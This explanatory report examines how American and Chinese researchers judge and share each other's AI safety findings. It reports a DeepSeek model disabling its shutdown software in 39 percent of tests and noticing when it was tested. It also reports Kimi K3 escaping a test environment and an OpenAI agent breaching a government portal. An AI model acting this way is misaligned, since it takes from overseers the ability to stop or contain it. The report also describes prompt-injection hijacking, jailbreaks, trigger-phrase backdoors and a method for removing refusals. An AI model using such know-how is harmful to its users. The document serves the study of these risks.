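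*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing scheme for weights, whether or not courts decide that weights are speech. Mark and Scher write that when a licensing scheme restricts speech, courts usually require clear standards, a prompt decision, and access to a judge, and they place the burden of justifying a refusal on the government. The NSA's framework can omit these protections because developers join it voluntarily. If Congress made it compulsory and courts treated releasing a model as speech, a secret threshold would be hard to reconcile with the requirement for clear standards.

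## Judging findings from a rival country

An AI safety paper can comply with classification and export control rules and still be judged unfavorably because of the country it comes from. A reviewer who marked it down for that reason would violate universalism, the norm that scientific claims should be judged regardless of their source. Few scientists would admit to this, so researchers look for it by comparing how people treat similar work from different countries.

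### The blind-review experiment

*Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) describes a controlled test at a conference on web search and data mining. The organisers randomly split the reviewers into two groups, one that could see authors' names and employers and one that could not. Nearly all of the 500 papers went to two reviewers from each group. The researchers used the blinded reviewers' scores to estimate each paper's quality, then checked whether the other group rated some authors' papers more favourably than those estimates would predict.

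| Feature of the paper | Odds of a favourable review, compared with an equally good paper without it | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| An author at Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook | 2.10 times | Yes |
| A famous author | 1.63 times | Yes |
| Top-50 university | 1.58 times | Yes |
| Same country as the reviewer | 1.15 times | No |
| From the United States | 1.01 times | No |

An odds multiplier of 2.10 would raise a paper's chance of a favourable review from one in five to about one in three.

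The results on country are reassuring but not conclusive. The 95 percent confidence interval for the same-country effect runs from about 0.7 to 1.9, so the experiment could have missed a bias towards authors from the reviewer's own country as large as the bias towards famous authors. It also didn't test Chinese papers separately. In an older experiment at the *American Economic Review*, summarised by Tomkins and colleagues, foreign authors did better when referees knew who they were.

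Reviewers who are indifferent to nationality can still disadvantage foreign researchers by favoring prestigious institutions. All four of the "top companies" in the experiment are American, so an author at Huawei or Baidu could not have benefited from the largest bias it found. Blind review prevents most of this bias, but much of the evidence on the most capable AI models comes from company safety reports and government evaluations, whose readers know who produced them.

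### Citations and joint papers

Scientists also judge work by choosing whether to cite it. In *Paper tiger?* (2025), Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay examined 3.75 million articles published in 461 leading journals between 2000 and 2021, and about 202 million citations to them. Chinese papers received 57.2 percent of their citations from China, while American papers received 37.1 percent of theirs from the United States.

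Those shares partly reflect size, because a country with many scientists has many people who might cite a compatriot. Qiu and colleagues therefore measure home bias like this:

*home bias = share of a country's citations that come from home − its share of the world's publications*

China produced about 15 percent of publications, but the share of its citations that came from within China was 42.3 percentage points higher. This gap, called home bias, was 15.9 points for the United States and 23.2 for Iran and India, the next highest after China. Distance and language do not explain China's figure. After adjustment for home bias, China falls from second to fourth in the world citation ranking, behind the United States, Britain and Germany.

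The measure cannot show that Western scientists ignore good Chinese work, because it comes out the same whether Chinese scientists cite each other unusually often or foreigners cite them unusually little. Qiu and colleagues mention institutional pressure and a wish to please referees as possible reasons for citing compatriots.

Even a direct measure of how much foreign researchers neglect a country's work would not show why they neglect it. Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2022) report in *Who Stands on the Shoulders of Chinese (Scientific) Giants?*, a study of chemistry, that in the raw data Chinese articles receive half as many American citations as articles from other countries. American chemists might be prejudiced, but they might also work on different problems, think the Chinese papers are weaker, or never have met the chemists who wrote them. To argue that bias is the cause, a researcher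 would have to compare papers of similar quality on the same topic.

Fewer personal contacts probably explain some of the gap. According to The Wire China, Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications from the past 25 years and found that US–Chinese collaboration in AI peaked in 2019. The pandemic stopped most travel the following year, so politics may not have caused all of the initial fall. American scientists also blame visa restrictions and the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage that ended up targeting mainly scholars of Chinese heritage. Researchers in China wrote 40 percent of the articles that the Association for Computing Machinery published in 2025, double their share in 2020. American computer scientists may therefore know fewer of the people who write their field's literature.

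None of these studies separates AI safety papers from other research. Foreign readers may also find few safety tests of particular models to cite. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies and found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6 percent, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies, and the Chinese companies may have run tests they did not publish.

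### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, evaluates a rival country's products and publishes the results. Critics of such tests often conflate three separate objections. The measurement may be wrong, the tester may have measured only what suited it, or a politician may draw a conclusion that a sound result does not support.

CAISI published its first large evaluation of Chinese models on 30 September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. The main results were:

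- **Ability.** The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, with the largest gaps in software engineering and cyberattack tasks.
- **Cost.** One American model cost 35 percent less on average for similar performance. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies it as OpenAI's GPT-5 mini.
- **Hijacking.** An attacker can hide instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to obey such instructions than the leading American models.
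- **Jailbreaks.** With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, against 8 percent for the American models.
- **Politics.** DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. The security news site iHLS reports that this test had 190 questions.

The gap in ability varied greatly by subject. GPT-5 solved 73.5 percent of one set of hacking tasks and DeepSeek's V3.1 solved 40 percent, but on a broad test of knowledge they scored 89.8 and 89.0 percent. CAISI published these figures that December with its evaluation of another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking.

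In May, CAISI (2026) estimated that the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. Its July report, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), was more favourable. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, made by the Beijing company Z.ai, to be roughly level with an OpenAI model released six months earlier and probably more resistant to hijacking than other models with downloadable weights. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on it. But it answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in ten test tasks it never refused to help develop a cyberattack.

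Later that month, CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. On average, it completed 17 of the 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network, while the strongest American models completed 28.5, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, though nobody was defending the network.

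### Were the measurements wrong?

DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro about level with American models released two months earlier, not eight. The two estimates differ largely because DeepSeek and CAISI used different tests, as CAISI's scores on six of its nine benchmarks suggest:

| Test | Who can see the tasks | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Anyone | 96% | 91% | 90% |
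| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Anyone | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Anyone | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Anyone | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated from some of the tasks) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | The ARC Prize Foundation and limited third parties | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | CAISI | 78% | 60% | 44% |

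DeepSeek's model nearly matches Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on the public science test and beats it in mathematics. It falls well behind on the two tests whose tasks are not public. Hidden tasks are less likely to have leaked into training data, but a sceptic in Beijing cannot check CAISI's PortBench results. The hacking test is the most useful for settling the dispute because it is public and shows a large gap.

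CAISI combined the scores using a method from educational testing. The method treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question, then estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best explain which models solved which tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 460 points below GPT-5.5, which means its odds of solving a given task are about one-fourteenth of GPT-5.5's. Each of the five subjects counts equally, so the abstract reasoning test affects the total more than any single mathematics test. Different weights could give a lag longer or shorter than eight months.

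There are good reasons to think CAISI did not rig the result. It committed to the overall set of tests in advance, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on the science test to confirm it was running the model correctly. For GLM-5.2, it used a special prompt from Z.ai on the mathematics questions, without which the scores would have been 5 to 10 percent lower. It also reported that in 2026 DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks, which undercut its earlier message about cost.

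Estimates from other organisations support the same conclusion, although they mostly concern newer models. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the research group Epoch AI put a later GLM model six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Mozilla estimated in September that models with downloadable weights were three to six months behind the leaders.

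The comparison of safeguards needs more care. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers with no added filters, as a user who downloads it might. It tested the American models with the filters their companies apply for public users. Both setups reflect ordinary use, but CAISI warns that results might differ on Z.ai's own online service.

### What outsiders can rerun

Z.ai has published GLM-5.2's weights, so a laboratory in São Paulo can download them and repeat much of CAISI's work. CAISI lists the settings it used, including the compressed version of the model it ran. The laboratory could first reproduce a score on which CAISI and Z.ai agree, then run a public benchmark and compare its result with CAISI's.

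CAISI's own figures for the same model sometimes differ between reports. ExploitBench, a public benchmark, measures how far a model can get in turning a software flaw into an attack. GLM-5.2 scores 21.4 percent on it in CAISI's report on that model and 24 percent in the joint report on Kimi K3. The difference is small and may come from a change in settings, but anyone with the model's weights and enough computing power can investigate it.

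The American half of the comparison is harder to check than the Chinese half. To test ability, CAISI used versions of American models with some safeguards switched off, which the public cannot get. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, notes that the American models compared with Kimi K3 were unnamed. They averaged 76.2 percent, against 32.2 percent for Kimi K3. Outsiders can check Kimi K3's score, although Moonshot had not yet released the weights when the report came out on 23 July.

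Outsiders cannot reproduce even a Chinese model's score when CAISI withholds the questions. CAISI's biology safeguards test uses private questions and measures whether a model answers and in how much detail, but not whether the answer is correct. A model that confidently gives a useless recipe could therefore look as dangerous as one that gives a working recipe. Outsiders cannot tell how often that happened, so the results deserve less weight than those of a test they can repeat.

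### Choosing what to measure

An accurate test can still be one-sided. CAISI asked American and Chinese models the same questions about Chinese Communist Party narratives, and its finding of censorship is believable. Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 percent of the party's talking points when asked in Chinese and 7 percent in English. But a test built around Chinese propaganda will mostly flag Chinese models. A Chinese institute could write 190 questions about misleading American official claims and might well get the opposite ranking.

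CAISI's public reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 no longer included results on censorship, so readers cannot tell whether the newer models are less censored. That August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick to ask whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda.

Political superiors can also influence when results appear. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but the results went unpublished for months because leaders at the Commerce Department could not decide what to do.

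The choice of whose results to publish may matter more. Despite the reported June order to stop publishing evaluations of advanced models, CAISI released its reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July. If the order existed, it either did not cover Chinese models or did not last. CAISI has published 21 pages on the strengths and weaknesses of GLM-5.2 but nothing comparable on Fable 5.

The centre's official tasks also treat the two countries differently. According to NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the centre's new name, the centre is to look for backdoors (hidden ways to make a system misbehave) and other covert behaviour in adversaries' systems, and to help ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards. The list does not mention that a disgruntled employee could also plant a backdoor in an American model.

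### Tests by Chinese institutions

Chinese institutions also publish unflattering results about Chinese models. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* describes 34 evaluations of a DeepSeek model by Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University. After a warning that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39 percent of tests, compared with 2 percent when testers explicitly told it to allow shutdown. Fangcun also found the model safer than earlier versions in several ways, and warned that it often seemed to recognise it was being tested.

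Fangcun used DeepSeek's public service and took no money from the company. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, works more closely with developers. It has run a safety benchmark with an industry alliance since April 2024, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, and its tests have covered Chinese models.

Some Chinese tests have also included American models. In July 2025 the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory published a risk analysis of leading models from both countries, covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and deception, among other areas. The laboratory concluded that no model had crossed its "red lines", the thresholds beyond which it considers risk intolerable. If it had wanted to embarrass American companies, it would probably have judged their models more harshly.

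Fangcun's results are valuable to foreigners partly because a group in Beijing has little to gain from exaggerating a Chinese model's faults. But they do not confirm CAISI's findings, because the two groups tested different DeepSeek models for different problems. If both ran the same public test on the same weights, any disagreement would have to come from the method, and each could look for the other's mistake.

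### Reading the results politically

Lutnick presented the 2025 evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates" and that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) repeated the description of Chinese models as "adversary AI". CAISI's results supported a warning about using DeepSeek's models for agents that read untrusted email, but not about foreign AI in general, because CAISI had tested no French or Canadian models. The GLM-5.2 report later showed that a Chinese model could resist hijacking much better.

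Lutnick took China's lag as a sign of American strength, while Khanna argued for urgency by citing estimates that China was only three to six months behind. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind, yet people in Washington keep describing China as catching up or winning. She thinks anxiety leads them to overreact to selective evidence. If she is right, better measurements alone will not change many minds.

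Politicians also tend to treat a fault in a rival country's model as specific to that country. In his letter, Khanna cites reports that Kimi K3 escaped a test environment and reached the open internet, and asks how the department will prevent similar incidents with Chinese models. The question is reasonable, but American models have the same problem. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health portal.

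The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) gave a more serious argument for considering origin when it warned in November that Chinese models may differ in ways that ordinary evaluations do not detect. For example, a developer could train a model to behave well until it receives a particular phrase, and a tester who never typed the phrase would see nothing wrong. A hospital choosing a model therefore has some reason to ask who built it and which government could pressure the builder.

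The possibility of undetected faults is a reason for caution about installing a product, but not for doubting a scientific finding. If a team at Z.ai publishes a way to detect hidden triggers, American researchers can check it without trusting Z.ai, by planting a trigger in a model of their own and seeing whether the method finds it. The possibility of undetected faults also does not justify accepting CAISI's unfavorable findings about Chinese models while dismissing its favorable ones, since the same tests produced both.

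## Proposals for sharing safety research between rival states

American and Chinese researchers can judge each other's safety findings fairly only if they can read them. Neither government will share everything, so researchers and policy groups have tried to work out which safety research a country could share with a rival without much harm to itself.

### Sorting research by what it gives away

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues give the most detailed treatment in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). They point out that rivals often cooperate on sensitive technology out of self-interest. The United States and China agreed to work together against cryptocurrency money laundering because criminals cross borders. Under the Open Skies Treaty, rival militaries flew unarmed aircraft over each other's territory to reduce the risk of unintended war.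 A leading country may even share a safety technology with its rivals, as the US did with the idea of coded locks for nuclear weapons.

AI safety researchers already work together across the rivalry. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the country whose researchers most often write AI safety papers with Americans, though most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. Universities usually check such partnerships by looking up the partner on sanctions lists and asking about military ties. Bucknall and colleagues think these checks pay too little attention to the technology itself, and propose looking at four risks:

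- **Capability everywhere.** Work meant to make AI safer may also make it more powerful or easier to deploy. A country that wanted to be the only one with the improvement would lose by sharing it.
- **Capability for the rival.** The rival may gain more than the leader does, from the results or from the people and equipment it gets to use.
- **Other secrets.** A team estimating how AI could attack a country's power grid needs to know a lot about the grid.
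- **Chances to do harm.** A partner could hide a backdoor in jointly built software or use shared computers for something else.

They then rate four areas of research against these risks:

| Area | Capability everywhere | Capability for the rival | Other secrets | Chances to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal/moderate | Minimal/moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
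| Infrastructure | Minimal/moderate | Minimal/moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal/moderate | Minimal/moderate | Moderate | Minimal/moderate |

Verification means confirming a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it. Confirming a claim both sides already know about teaches neither how to build a better model. Similarly, under the Open Skies Treaty, aircraft carried only certified sensors with a fixed resolution, so each country knew in advance how much the other would see. Inspectors in a data centre could still notice its security systems, or a partner who helped design the check could know how to cheat it. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in the open and paying people who find flaws.

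Protocols are written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a standard for guarding model weights. They score best because they mostly record what everyone involved already knows. States and companies sometimes misuse international standards for their own advantage, though Bucknall and colleagues regard this as the exception. Their example is telecommunications standards that Chinese organisations largely pushed through, and that China can then enforce on foreign firms.

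Infrastructure, meaning shared computers and software for safety research, scores worst because a cluster that runs safety experiments can just as easily train a weapons model. But that rating doesn't reflect how much the category varies. Sharing Inspect, UK AISI's free testing software, discloses almost nothing sensitive, and a partner who misuses a shared cluster is easier to catch than one working alone.

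Sharing evaluations adds little capability directly, because they measure a model without improving it. But good testers know how to get the best performance from a model. Researchers found that telling language models to "think step by step" raised their scores on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their products. A test of a dangerous ability also gives anyone trying to create that ability a way to measure progress. The risk of revealing other secrets depends on the subject, because tests for weapons knowledge draw on specialist expertise and tests for biased or false answers usually don't.

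Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols are the easiest areas for cooperation, but they do not rule out the other two. Their ratings are judgements, and all 22 authors work at institutions in North America or Europe. A Chinese team might worry less about a rival catching up and more about inspectors.

The paper also does not assess how much each kind of cooperation would help. This matters for protocols, which it rates most favourably, because they are safe to share largely because they contain little that is new. A common definition of an incident would still let two countries compare their records, but scientists usually learn most from colleagues who know something they don't.

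### Applying the method to two findings

The same risks apply to interpretability, although it is not among the four areas. In 2024 a team led by Andy Arditi studied how 13 openly available chat models refuse harmful requests. A model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The team compared these numbers for harmful and harmless requests and found a single pattern in each model that controlled refusal. Removing the pattern made the models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

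The American nuclear agency's year of testing Claude for weapons knowledge makes a useful contrast. Under Bucknall and colleagues' method, sharing the two with a rival would probably rate like this:

| Risk | The refusal finding | The nuclear tests |
|---|---|---|
| Capability everywhere | Minimal: a model that stops refusing knows no more than before | Minimal/moderate: testers need ways of drawing out the model's best answers |
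| Capability for the rival | Minimal: the team's models included Chinese ones | Moderate: the rival gets those techniques and a measure of progress |
| Other secrets | Minimal: public models and general methods | High: an expert's mark can reveal which design ideas work |
| Chances to do harm | Minimal/moderate: anyone with a model's weights can remove its refusals | Moderate: joint testing might require access to a model with its safeguards off |

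The paper rates nothing "high", probably because it averages over whole research areas. Evaluations, for example, include both tests of a model's nuclear knowledge and tests for false statements about history, which no government would treat alike.

The method also misses a risk posed by the refusal finding. Its four risks concern what a rival state could gain by cooperating, but the people most likely to misuse this finding are ordinary criminals, who need only read the paper. An author deciding whether to publish has to consider criminals as well.

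The nuclear tests leave more room for cooperation than the table suggests, because a team can rate the parts of a project separately. Without sharing any questions, the American agency could tell Chinese specialists how many experts marked each answer, how they settled disagreements and how they measured false alarms, all of which would count as a protocol. A Chinese laboratory could then run a similar test using its own country's secrets.

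The main objection to going any further is that sensitive information could leak. Even if experts agree to discuss only methods, a remark about why they dropped one question may reveal what they consider dangerous. Bucknall and colleagues propose evaluating less sensitive subjects together. This works well for bias and false statements but doesn't help much with weapons, where most of a test's value comes from specialist knowledge that nobody can share.

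### The Quincy Institute's "smart openness"

In April 2026 the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours restraint in foreign policy, published a scheme covering all of science. Quincy Institute's *Community Guidelines for Smart Openness In US Research Collaboration* argues that American researchers now have to guess which Chinese collaborations will get them into trouble, so many avoid all of them. It wants scientists to replace the guessing with a list that sorts fields into three categories:

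- **Green** fields are fully open. They include pure mathematics, astronomy and earthquake warning.
- **Yellow** fields are unclassified but need care. Researchers would register their projects, and university security officers would decide on particular collaborations using standard criteria.
- **Red** fields are classified or restricted to Americans.

The scheme uses three considerations from the National Academies: the nature of the risk, its likelihood and its consequences. A field is green if all three are low, and yellow if at least one is elevated. It is red if two or more are high, or if the consequences alone would be catastrophic. These rules are less precise than they look, because the "nature" of a risk is a kind of harm, such as military or economic, which cannot be rated low or high.

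AI and machine learning start out red, along with six other "boundary" fields, until experts divide them up. Theoretical machine learning and language processing might then move to yellow or green, and computer vision and autonomous decision systems to yellow, while autonomous targeting would stay red. AI safety has no entry of its own. The refusal finding could plausibly end up green, since it is public and concerns a problem that every country has. The nuclear tests would be red because of their possible consequences.

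In the meantime, the provisional red rating could do harm. It rules out international collaboration outside cleared channels, although an American and a Chinese professor can often write a publishable paper on interpretability together without a licence. A cautious university that adopted the draft list unchanged would be stricter than export law. The brief presents the list as a starting point for discussion, which is a fair defence, but administrators tend to apply the ratings and overlook the caveats.

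The yellow category is also unclear about China. One part of the brief limits it to allies, such as the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). Another part urges Americans to seek partners in fields where China leads and bring the knowledge home. If only allies qualify, a researcher from New Zealand could join a yellow project but an equally good one from Brazil could not. That would depart from universalism as much as existing rules do. The brief doesn't settle which countries count as allies.

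To turn the draft into policy, major scientific bodies would convene panels of specialists in each field and review the list every year. Government officials would advise but not vote. An independent organisation would keep the register of yellow projects, recording the partner and the general subject but no details of the research. A policy would forbid using the records for surveillance or enforcement. Scientists who remember the China Initiative may doubt this protection, because the organisation would still have to answer a subpoena.

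A green rating on such a list would not restore Pentagon funding to a university that works with an institution on the 1286 List, or exempt it from the National Science Foundation's planned ban. It could still help the many researchers whose partners are not on any government list, and who currently have nothing to show a dean who is worried about the collaboration.

Bucknall and colleagues' method suits AI safety better than the Quincy scheme because it assesses the activity, and two people in the same field, or even the same office, can do work with very different risks. The Quincy scheme's practical advantage is that someone without technical training could use it.

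### International bodies and China's place in them

Scientists and governments already exchange safety knowledge through several international bodies, some of which include China.

| Body | Who belongs | What passes between them | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Independent experts, with an advisory panel nominated by governments, including China's | Summaries of published evidence | Every claim, against the research it cites |
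| Singapore Consensus | Individual researchers from 11 countries, including China | Views on what to research next | The published list of priorities |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Invited Western and Chinese scientists | Opinions and proposals, in private | Only the joint statements |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Government bodies from the US, Britain, Japan, Kenya and others, but not China | Test methods, software and results | Published summaries, and the tests themselves if the tools and model are public |

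The International AI Safety Report grew out of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park. It is led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of Bucknall's co-authors. Bucknall and colleagues note that 30 countries, including the US and China, took part in the interim edition of May 2024, along with the European Union and the United Nations. The report only reviews work that is already public, so the risk of leaks is very small. Politics is a bigger threat than leaks. According to Time magazine, the United States declined to back the February 2026 edition, although China continued its support.

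More than 100 researchers, including some from American companies and Chinese universities, drew up the Singapore Consensus after meeting in Singapore in April 2025. The Singapore Consensus divides safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after deployment, and argues that even competitors have an interest in sharing some of the results.

Free-riding threatens this kind of plan. If American laboratories pay for research on the agreed priorities and publish it, Chinese companies could use the results, do little safety research of their own and spend the savings on more powerful models. The worry is reasonable, since leading Chinese companies have published few safety results.

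Supporters of sharing safety research usually argue that a country can still use a method after a rival adopts it, and that safer Chinese models protect Americans too. This is a good reason to publish even if the rival shares nothing in return. The argument is weaker if the money a rival saves by using shared research speeds up a race, so governments could agree that each will fund part of the work. The Singapore Consensus does not commit anyone to funding it.

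The International Dialogues on AI Safety are "track II" talks, in which participants do not formally represent their governments, so scientists can suggest ideas that officials would need clearance to raise. At a 2024 meeting in Venice, the participants recommended joint work on verification, which Bucknall and colleagues also rate as a relatively safe area for cooperation. The two sources are not fully independent, because Bucknall's coauthor Siddiqui works at the Safe AI Forum, which helps run the dialogues, and another coauthor, Bengio, took part in them. Outsiders can judge the arguments in the dialogues' statements but cannot tell what the participants failed to agree on.

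The network of safety institutes began in November 2024 and does the most hands-on work of the four. Its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. In its first joint test, several institutes ran the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1, to see whether their results would be comparable. They used Inspect and Moonshot, a similar tool from Singapore. Anyone can download the tools and the model, so a laboratory outside the network could attempt the same test.

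China takes part in scientific exchanges of published evidence and opinions, but not in joint testing by government institutes. Even the joint American and British assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, had no Chinese partner. China has its own counterpart to these institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese institutions launched in February 2025.

There is a decent case for inviting the Chinese association to some of the network's tests. The first exercise covered general knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages, none of which involves weapons secrets. Bucknall and colleagues point out that tests in many languages need people who know those languages and cultures, and an institute in Beijing would have many such people. The network could keep tests of cyberattack ability among its present members. Members might still fear that a Chinese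 institute would learn their methods and disclose little in return, so the invitation should cover only tests in which every participant publishes its settings and results.

### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

The US and Chinese governments held an official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start a new round of talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the first meeting in New York on 20 September. China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

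Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), lists an AI dialogue on "risks and benefits", with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The American account is similar, but Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The White House also claimed that both leaders had agreed to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*), but Xinhua's bulletin kept the ordinary term.

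The difference in wording would matter if either side used it to limit what counts as an incident. "Superintelligence" usually means a system far more capable than any human, but breaking into a hospital's computers doesn't require one. Trump uses the term for AI in general, so he probably did not intend a narrower agreement, but someone will have to write a definition. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, asking whether an incident means a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who will answer at each end.

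Chinese negotiators seem to have had similar questions in mind. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, cites someone involved in the talks and sets out three subjects for November:

1. The two sides would agree on what makes a risk "major" and which kinds of model behaviour count as a serious loss of control.
2. They would settle which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen if a country fails to report one.
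3. They would bring more countries into the discussion.

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to share "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times, which would be closer to an exchange of research. General testing procedures would fall into protocols, the category Bucknall and colleagues consider safest. Officials would need to avoid sharing the techniques that draw out a model's most dangerous answers.

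#### Did the November exchange take place?

It is unclear whether the promised exchange happened. Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November and discussed AI. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, Xinhua reported only Xi's more general remark that the two countries should keep AI under human control.

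The leaders' conversation does not seem to have counted as the dialogue. On 24 November Caixin still reported that the next round was set for that month, and udn, a Taiwanese news site, gave the date as 27 November. No public report appears to confirm that the officials met that day or cancelled the meeting. Neither government seems to have announced that the incident channel is working.

The dialogue is also tied to trade, which gives it powerful sponsors and regular meetings but means a dispute over tariffs or chips could interrupt it. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

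#### Unequal disclosure and intelligence gathering

The channel could be useful even if the two governments share no research through it. If an American company's AI agents got into a Chinese power company, much as OpenAI's got into an Australian government site, Beijing would have to decide quickly whether it was under attack. An early call from Washington might prevent retaliation.

Such a channel works badly if only one side is candid. The American official would have to admit that a company had lost control of its agents, and might have to explain how. If a Chinese laboratory had a similar accident a year later, the Chinese government could stay silent. Deadlines and penalties of the kind Yuyuan Tantian describes would help only if the other side could find out about the accident.

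For this reason, the channel should start with incidents that have already crossed the border. The affected country will probably find traces anyway, so the reporting country gives away less and gains more by explaining what happened. This leaves out accidents that stay inside a laboratory, which may be the ones safety researchers most want to study. Scientists could perhaps share reports of those later, with the company's name and the technical details removed.

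Some American supporters of the dialogue value it partly as a source of intelligence. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former officials think the talks give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This argument may persuade sceptics in Congress, but it also gives Beijing a reason to send delegates who know little or have orders to reveal nothing, and American officials have the same reason to hold back.

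Officials can reduce the risk of revealing sensitive information by agreeing in writing what they will discuss, as the American and Russian weapons laboratories did in the 1990s. Some risk remains, because even the questions a delegation asks reveal what it is worried about. A government might accept that risk for a shared definition of an incident or a working phone line, which both sides need for their own protection, but it has much less reason to accept it for a general exchange of views.

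## Checking a result without disclosing the material behind it

Even friendly talks between governments will not give foreign scientists access to a classified test or a company's model weights. The holders of such material can still give outsiders some reason to believe a claim about it by showing the evidence to a reviewer whom others trust, running the test inside hardware that neither side can see inside, or supplying a mathematical proof of the result.

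### Outside reviewers who publish their own judgement

METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI models, has reviewed several reports in which Anthropic assesses the dangers of its own models. A review goes roughly like this:

1. Anthropic drafts a report arguing that a model's risk is low, and marks the passages it will not publish.
2. METR reads the whole text along with internal documents, and puts questions to the staff.
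3. METR publishes its own assessment and tries to indicate where it relies on evidence that readers cannot see.
4. If Anthropic changes the report in a way that affects METR's opinion, METR reviews it again.

In October 2025, METR (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 carried a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful acts a model takes on its own. METR also saw a draft critique by Anthropic's stress-testing team and interviewed key employees. For a later review, METR received answers to more than two dozen questions about specific parts of a report.

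Anthropic cut five passages from its public report on Claude Opus 4.6. In its March review, METR (2026) considered the scope of the cuts, whether Anthropic's reasons were sound, and whether the cuts balanced the company's interests fairly against the public's. It also considered whether any cut affected a point on which METR disagreed with the report. A reader in Brazil therefore learns METR's opinion, how much text is missing and whether METR thinks that matters. She still has to trust METR's judgement and Anthropic's candour about what it gave METR. People outside a nuclear weapons laboratory are in much the same position, except that the laboratory's reviewers do not publish their findings.

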